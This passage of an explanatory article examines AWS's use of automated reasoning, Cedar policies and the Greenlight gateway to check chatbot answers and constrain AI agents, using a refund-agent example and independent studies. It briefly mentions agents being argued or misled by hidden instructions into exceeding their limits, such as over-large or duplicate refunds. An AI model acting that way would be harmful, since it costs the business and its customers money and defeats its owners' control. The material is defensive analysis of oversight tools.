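But the park also sells credits at 60 cents on the dollar, which can cover up to half the fee. Buying $15 of credits costs $9 and brings the total down to $35.34, so the senior can get in. The credits look like a bad deal because using them limits the senior discount to 25%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer correct, but the solver found the counterexample.

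An and colleagues also tested something close to van der Putten's suggestion by giving the extracted rules to their panel of LLM judges. When the judges had the rules instead of the source document, wrong approvals fell from 26 to 18 out of 1,566 decisions. When they had both, wrong approvals rose to 37. Neither version reached 99% soundness.

In *VERAFI*, two other AWS researchers, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026), used Bedrock's tools to formalize accounting and securities rules, then put the rules in the prompt of an AI agent that answers financial questions. The agent got 94.7% of its answers right, 4.3 percentage points more than without the rules. Although the "V" in VERAFI stands for "verified", the rules only guided the model. No solver checked the answers, and nothing in the method flags the 5.3% that were wrong.

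Van der Putten's question has a fairly good answer, but his warning is still valid, and AWS largely agrees with it. In *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic*, Cook (2025) wrote that he would question any tool that claimed to prove that a home furnace will not break, but he recommended the method for matters such as eligibility for family medical leave. Miller's example of a poor fit was an advertising campaign that must be both empathetic and assertive.

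AWS also lists practical limits. The checks work only in US English, can't detect off-topic answers, and don't protect against malicious instructions hidden in the text. The company advises against using them where ordinary code would do, such as checking that a password meets requirements.

### How well do models translate rules?

The most direct independent evidence on translation comes from a study of the kind of policy Rungta's team works on. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) had language models explain 587 AWS access policies in English. Each model then tried to rebuild the policy from its own explanation, and software checked whether the new policy allowed exactly the same requests as the original. The best model, Grok 3, succeeded 93.7% of the time, but another reasoning model succeeded only 36% of the time.

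The researchers also showed the models each policy with 20 requests and asked which requests the policy would allow. No reasoning model got more than 67.9% right, and guessing would get about half. So Grok 3 was much better at writing a policy than at working out what one does. This supports AWS's approach of having LLMs translate and a solver reason in its checks. But even Grok 3 wrote about one policy in 16 incorrectly, despite working from its own explanation.

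Vatsa and colleagues see a paradox here. If an administrator can specify a policy completely, existing tools can compile it without an LLM. If the specification is ambiguous, there is nothing definite to check the LLM's version against. This seems too pessimistic, because people often recognize a mistake in a rule that they couldn't have written correctly themselves. The researchers' own tool relies on this by describing which requests a policy allows, much as Access Analyzer lists who has access. In a user study, it raised accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change from 39% to 93%.

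Some rules are hard to write in a solver's language. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, cite the formalism in the AWS paper as an example of one too restricted for many real policies. One of their test policies requires a chatbot to pass a customer to a human when the customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times, even if in different words. To apply this policy, software has to find the relevant messages, decide which ones mean the same thing, and count them.

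SCOPE turns such a policy into a Python program that asks a small language model narrow questions and combines the answers. On the customer-support task, a small OpenAI model was right 56% of the time when it judged whole conversations, and 82% of the time when SCOPE's program questioned it. The verdicts were also more consistent. On a task about identifying items on a screen, two open-weight models using SCOPE changed their answers on 5–7% of cases over five runs, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 without it.

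SCOPE looks for errors in the program using counterexamples that one LLM writes and another labels. Without a solver, it can't guarantee that no errors remain. Mazza and Levi accept this limitation so that they can handle policies that no solver can process. They didn't test AWS's product, so their results don't show which approach is better for a policy that both can express.

Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, describe their system for checking reports on damaged medical devices. It uses exact comparison for dates and serial numbers and a neural measure of similarity for free text. It caught over 83% of errors in structured details and 72% of invented statements.

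In May 2026, AWS applied its own method to software requirements by adding a requirements analysis to Kiro, its AI coding tool (SiliconANGLE, 2026). An LLM rewrites a developer's vague request as testable criteria, the software translates these into logic, and an SMT solver analyzes them before Kiro writes any code. The setting suits the method because an ambiguous requirement goes back to the developer who wrote it, who knows what they meant by it, whereas a chatbot's customer usually can't say what the airline meant by its refund policy.

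## How does the argument apply to AI agents, and where does it fit among other safeguards?

A chatbot that misreads a refund policy gives the customer bad advice, but an agent may send the money before anyone notices the mistake. AWS added agents that process refunds to its customer-service software in the week of re:Invent 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

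At the re:Invent roundtable a year earlier, Rungta had described how AWS wants to control what agents do. Her "soft but deterministic boundaries" are policies written in Cedar, which she presented as a common language for ordinary software and agents. She told MENA TECH that AWS designs the services that apply those policies to be provably correct. That promise covers the software that decides whether an agent may act, but not the agent's own reasoning, which still comes from a language model.

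### A refund agent with a $100 limit

Cedar evaluates each request based on who is asking, the action, the resource it affects, and a context with further facts such as an amount. Each policy either permits or forbids certain requests. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does, which is also how AWS's older access policies work.

Suppose a shop lets an agent refund up to $100, except on orders that its fraud team is reviewing. With amounts in whole dollars, the policies might read:

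```
permit (principal == Agent::"refunds",
        action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 100 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
when { resource.underReview };
```

| The agent's request | Permit matches | Forbid matches | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $80 on an ordinary order | Yes | No | Allow |
| Refund $140 on an ordinary order | No | No | Refuse |
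| Refund $80 on an order under review | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Delete the customer's account | No | No | Refuse |

An SMT solver can confirm that the limit holds for every possible request. An excessive refund would need an amount that is at most 100 and also greater than 100, so the formula has no solution. This result holds whichever language model the agent uses.

Nevertheless, the policy mistakenly permits a refund of minus $500, which payment software might treat as a charge to the customer. The proof about the $100 limit is valid but doesn't reveal the problem, because nobody asked about negative amounts. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Cook said the scariest failures are silent ones, in which an agent is "technically authorised to do something its designers never intended". He said formal verification eliminates this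 risk, but it does so only for properties someone thinks to state. A tool that lists everything a policy allows, as Access Analyzer does for cloud permissions, would at least make the minus sign easier to notice.

### Why the check sits outside the model

The shop could instead write the limit into the agent's instructions. The agent would usually obey, but its output also depends on the customer's messages and any documents it has read. AWS therefore puts the rules in a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway blocks a $140 refund however persuasively the customer has argued. AWS's product for this, Policy in AgentCore, dates from re:Invent 2025, according to Runtime. S&P Global (2026) described a preview feature that turns rules in everyday language into Cedar.

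Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst at the research firm Infotech, similarly said in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) that a checkpoint outside an agent can stop it from doing something it shouldn't, even if misleading text leads it to try. He added that every relevant action must pass through the checkpoint and the connected tools must work as described.

Agents' actions are also easier to check with logic than chatbots' answers are. Language models have to translate a sentence about parental leave into logic before a solver can check it, and they may get it wrong. A refund request, by contrast, reaches the gateway as a named action with an amount attached. Frank Dickson, an analyst at Dickson Research, told CBINEWS that logic is very good at handling such structured requests.

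However, the gateway has little information about the situation and can't determine whether a parcel arrived broken unless another system supplies that fact. A rule about single requests also doesn't account for earlier ones. An agent that loses track of its work could refund the same $80 order twice, and both requests would pass.

### What Greenlight proves and what it enforces

AWS Greenlight, which entered preview at re:Invent 2026, can prevent the double refund. Dickson says its rules can depend on what has already happened in a task, so the shop could forbid a second refund on the same order.

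Most of the mathematical checking happens before the agent runs. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that an LLM drafts rules from company documents and records of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicts between the rules and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Dickson describes a search through every order in which the agent might call its tools. Such a search can reveal permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as reading customer records and posting to a public website. Before approving a rule, the team can see which past calls it would have blocked.

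Once the agent is running, the gateway checks each call against the approved rules and blocks violations. It also blocks any tool or network destination that the team hasn't approved. AWS's proofs are about the rules, and nobody has proved anything about what the language model will try to do.

Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, quotes Preethi C N, AWS's director of AgentCore, promising "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". That is reasonable for calls that pass through the gateway, but it doesn't mean that all of the agent's actions will be right. Garman went further and said "there is no chance of misinterpretation", according to Mzekandaba. But an LLM drafts the rules and can misread documents, as AWS's own test with the airline's refund policy showed. Dickson objects that proving a rulebook mathematically consistent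 doesn't prove it correct. He praises AWS's documentation for listing the assumptions behind each result, including that tools accurately report what they did.

There is little evidence yet of how Greenlight performs in practice, and no figures have turned up for how many harmful actions it stops or how many legitimate ones it blocks by mistake. LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company, wants to use Greenlight to check agents against thousands of lending policies, and Delta Air Lines also plans to use it. Presidio, a consulting firm, told Millward that it has been experimenting with some of the new services.

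AWS has a commercial reason to promise certainty. A Morgan Stanley report that Millward cites found that security and trust limit companies' AI spending more than any other factor. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Banks on Trust to Drive Business Adoption of AI Agents* (2026), AWS is counting on stronger safeguards and lower prices to win business as Microsoft and Google close the gap.

### How much would this help Garman's agent?

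Garman's agent, which errs on 0.1% of its steps, has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. Greenlight can only stop errors that break a written rule. Suppose half of the errors break one, and the agent finds a correct alternative each time the gateway blocks it. The error rate then falls to 0.05%, and the chance of a run without errors rises to 61%. If nine in ten errors break a rule, the chance is 90%, but if only one in ten does, it is 41%. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the share of errors that break a rule, which each company would have to measure for itself.

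Garman's figure also assumes that errors are independent. An error rate of 0.1% means an average of one error per 1,000-step run. If the errors cluster, so that one run in ten has ten errors and the others have none, 90% of runs succeed without any new safeguard. That agent's main problem would be a particular kind of task it handles badly, and better training might fix it.

### Seven ways to make AI more reliable

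Rungta's own comparisons of methods are few. In 2019 she contrasted learning from data with reasoning from rules, and in 2024 she suggested that smaller, specialized language models would make automated reasoning easier to apply. The comparisons with testing, human review and LLM judges come from her colleagues at AWS. Neither she nor they appear to have compared all seven of these methods together:

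| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Better training | The model errs less often on the tasks that testers tried | Whether the next action is right |
| Smaller, specialized model | The model performs well on a narrow task | How it handles anything unusual |
| Retrieval of documents | The model had the relevant text | Whether it applied the text correctly |
| Second model as judge | Another model finds the output acceptable | Errors that both models make |
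| Property-based testing | A stated rule held in thousands of generated cases | Cases that the software didn't generate |
| Human review | A person who knows the situation approves | Lapses of attention |
| Proof | A stated rule holds in every case that the formal description covers | Whether the rule and the description are right |

Training, specialization and retrieval make an agent more likely to choose a correct action, which a gateway can't do. A judge model can assess qualities that a solver can't, such as whether a reply is rude. But in AWS's test of written answers, the judge models approved more wrong answers than the logical checks did.

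Property-based testing is the safeguard most similar to proof. A programmer states a property, such as "no approved refund exceeds $100", and software generates thousands of requests to look for one that breaks it. If a fault affects one request in a million, 10,000 random requests have only about a 1% chance of finding it. A good generator improves the odds by trying amounts near the limit, but the fault could still be there after a run without failures. A proof would rule it out if the formal description of the software is accurate.

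Testing has the advantage of running the real program, and Cedar's developers use both testing and proof. They wrote a compact version of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of it. Then they gave the same random requests to that version and to the production code to check that the two agree.

AWS tends to compare proof with weaker kinds of testing. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and now works at AWS, told Computer Weekly that exhaustively testing a complex protocol could take longer than the lifetime of the sun. That is a good argument against exhaustive testing, but it doesn't apply to property-based testing, which only takes samples. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports AWS as saying that a policy shown to hold in one scenario can be trusted in any other. This misdescribes the method, since success in one scenario proves nothing about the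 next. A proof is reliable because it covers all scenarios at once.

AWS also stresses the cost of human review. In *Prove It, Part 2*, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) promise "full coverage at a fraction of the cost of manual QA" (quality assurance). "Full coverage" means every case under the written rules. A human reviewer may notice that a rule is missing, but Bellamkonda points out that people who approve one action after another eventually miss things.

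Amazon itself keeps people in charge of its hardest security decisions. Its chief security officer, Steve Schmidt, says in *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up* (Knight, 2026) that people still sign off on countermeasures that could be intrusive. Dickson recommends keeping a person involved in any irreversible action until there is good reason to trust the rules.

AWS's own *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* recommends giving agents more permissions after sustained reliability and removing them when performance drops. This approach is hard to reconcile with Cook's claim that only neurosymbolic AI can deliver trust, but it works well alongside Cedar because an agent's track record can determine its limit and the gateway can enforce it. The shop's agent might start with refunds of up to $20 and work up to $100.

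### AI as the reviewer

Rungta told MENA TECH that roughly 80% of security spending goes to reacting to incidents and 20% to preventing them, and that she wants to reverse the split. One of her main examples of prevention was the AWS Security Agent, which AWS teams had used for months to review designs and code. It also runs penetration tests, which are controlled attempts to break into an application. AWS (2025) announced that the agent "automatically validates" a company's security requirements, but an AI system does this validation.

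Rungta's plan uses proof for a few critical components and AI for the much larger job of reviewing everything built around them. She would extend this to legal compliance. In her example, a company building a financial app for Greece asks an agent which rules apply. The agent finds the regulations, turns them into technical controls and monitors the system as it changes. Most of this work is interpretation, and a solver could help only once someone has decided what the controls should be. Rungta expects new jobs in defining, overseeing and validating such controls.

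Attacks are also getting faster. Schmidt told Knight that an attacker recently set off one of Amazon's detection sensors in 87 seconds, which used to take hours or longer. This supports Rungta's view that reacting afterwards is too late, though the sensor is itself a tool for reacting.

Project C2, which combines AI with automated reasoning to look for bugs, has found more than 800 in 22 open-source projects, according to Brooker. They include timing errors, which depend on the order of events and are the kind of bug Rungta studied for her doctorate. When three machines use Paxos, a protocol for agreeing on a value, a single round can happen in over 90,000 ways, even if no messages get lost.

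These results are easier to assess than Greenlight's, because a project's maintainers can examine each bug and the proposed fix. But the total doesn't show how many bugs remain. Brooker says, based on AWS's experience, that even the best models can't diagnose and fix such problems without mathematical tools. An omission also does less harm in bug hunting than in authorization, because a missed bug leaves the software no worse than before, while a missing rule may let an agent send money it shouldn't.

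### When the rules permit a mistake

An $80 refund can satisfy every policy and still go to someone who was owed nothing. An agent can also do harm by failing to act. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. The $100 limit is a safety property, so a gateway that refused every request would satisfy it even though no customer would get a refund.

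A strict limit can also be unfair, since a customer with a good claim for $101 gets nothing from the shop's agent. Rungta's boundaries are "soft" in that the shop can raise the limit later, but this customer needs an exception now. A better rule would send larger claims to an employee. Logic can guarantee that no refund over $100 goes out without a person's approval, although it can't determine whether the claim is fair.

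In a harder example from Bellamkonda, a finance department can set a cap on refunds, but an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers needs interpretation. A company could have a language model label customers as upset and then write a rule about the label, but the gateway would apply the rule exactly even when the label was wrong. Tact and fairness also need interpretation, because people disagree about what each requires in a particular case.

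Greenlight can also infer rules from how agents have behaved, which Garman said catches nuances that nobody wrote down. But this can also turn past mistakes into rules. If agents have been wrongly denying valid claims for months, a rule inferred from their records could make those denials official policy unless a reviewer notices.

### Getting people to use the tools

Rungta acknowledges that the tools help only if people adopt them. AWS says developers need no expertise in automated reasoning to use Greenlight, but according to Millward, Garman told AWS's consulting partners that customers "need your help" to put its new products into practice. Companies still need someone who can work out what the rules should be, though that person may not have to be a logician. Bellamkonda expects the security, legal, communications and finance departments all to want a say.

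Rungta hopes for the kind of user pressure that made website certificates standard, but much of that pressure came from browsers, which checked certificates automatically and warned visitors. Customers who deal with a company's agent get no such warning. A basic certificate also confirms only who controls a web address, and a dishonest shop can easily get one. Similarly, provable authorization would show that an agent follows its owner's rules, even if those rules treat customers badly.

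Her comparison also depends on a standard that companies share. Cedar is open source, and Microsoft released its own open-source toolkit for governing agents in April 2026. But Bellamkonda notes that AWS has published no terms for exporting Greenlight policies, so customers don't yet know whether they could take their rules to another vendor.
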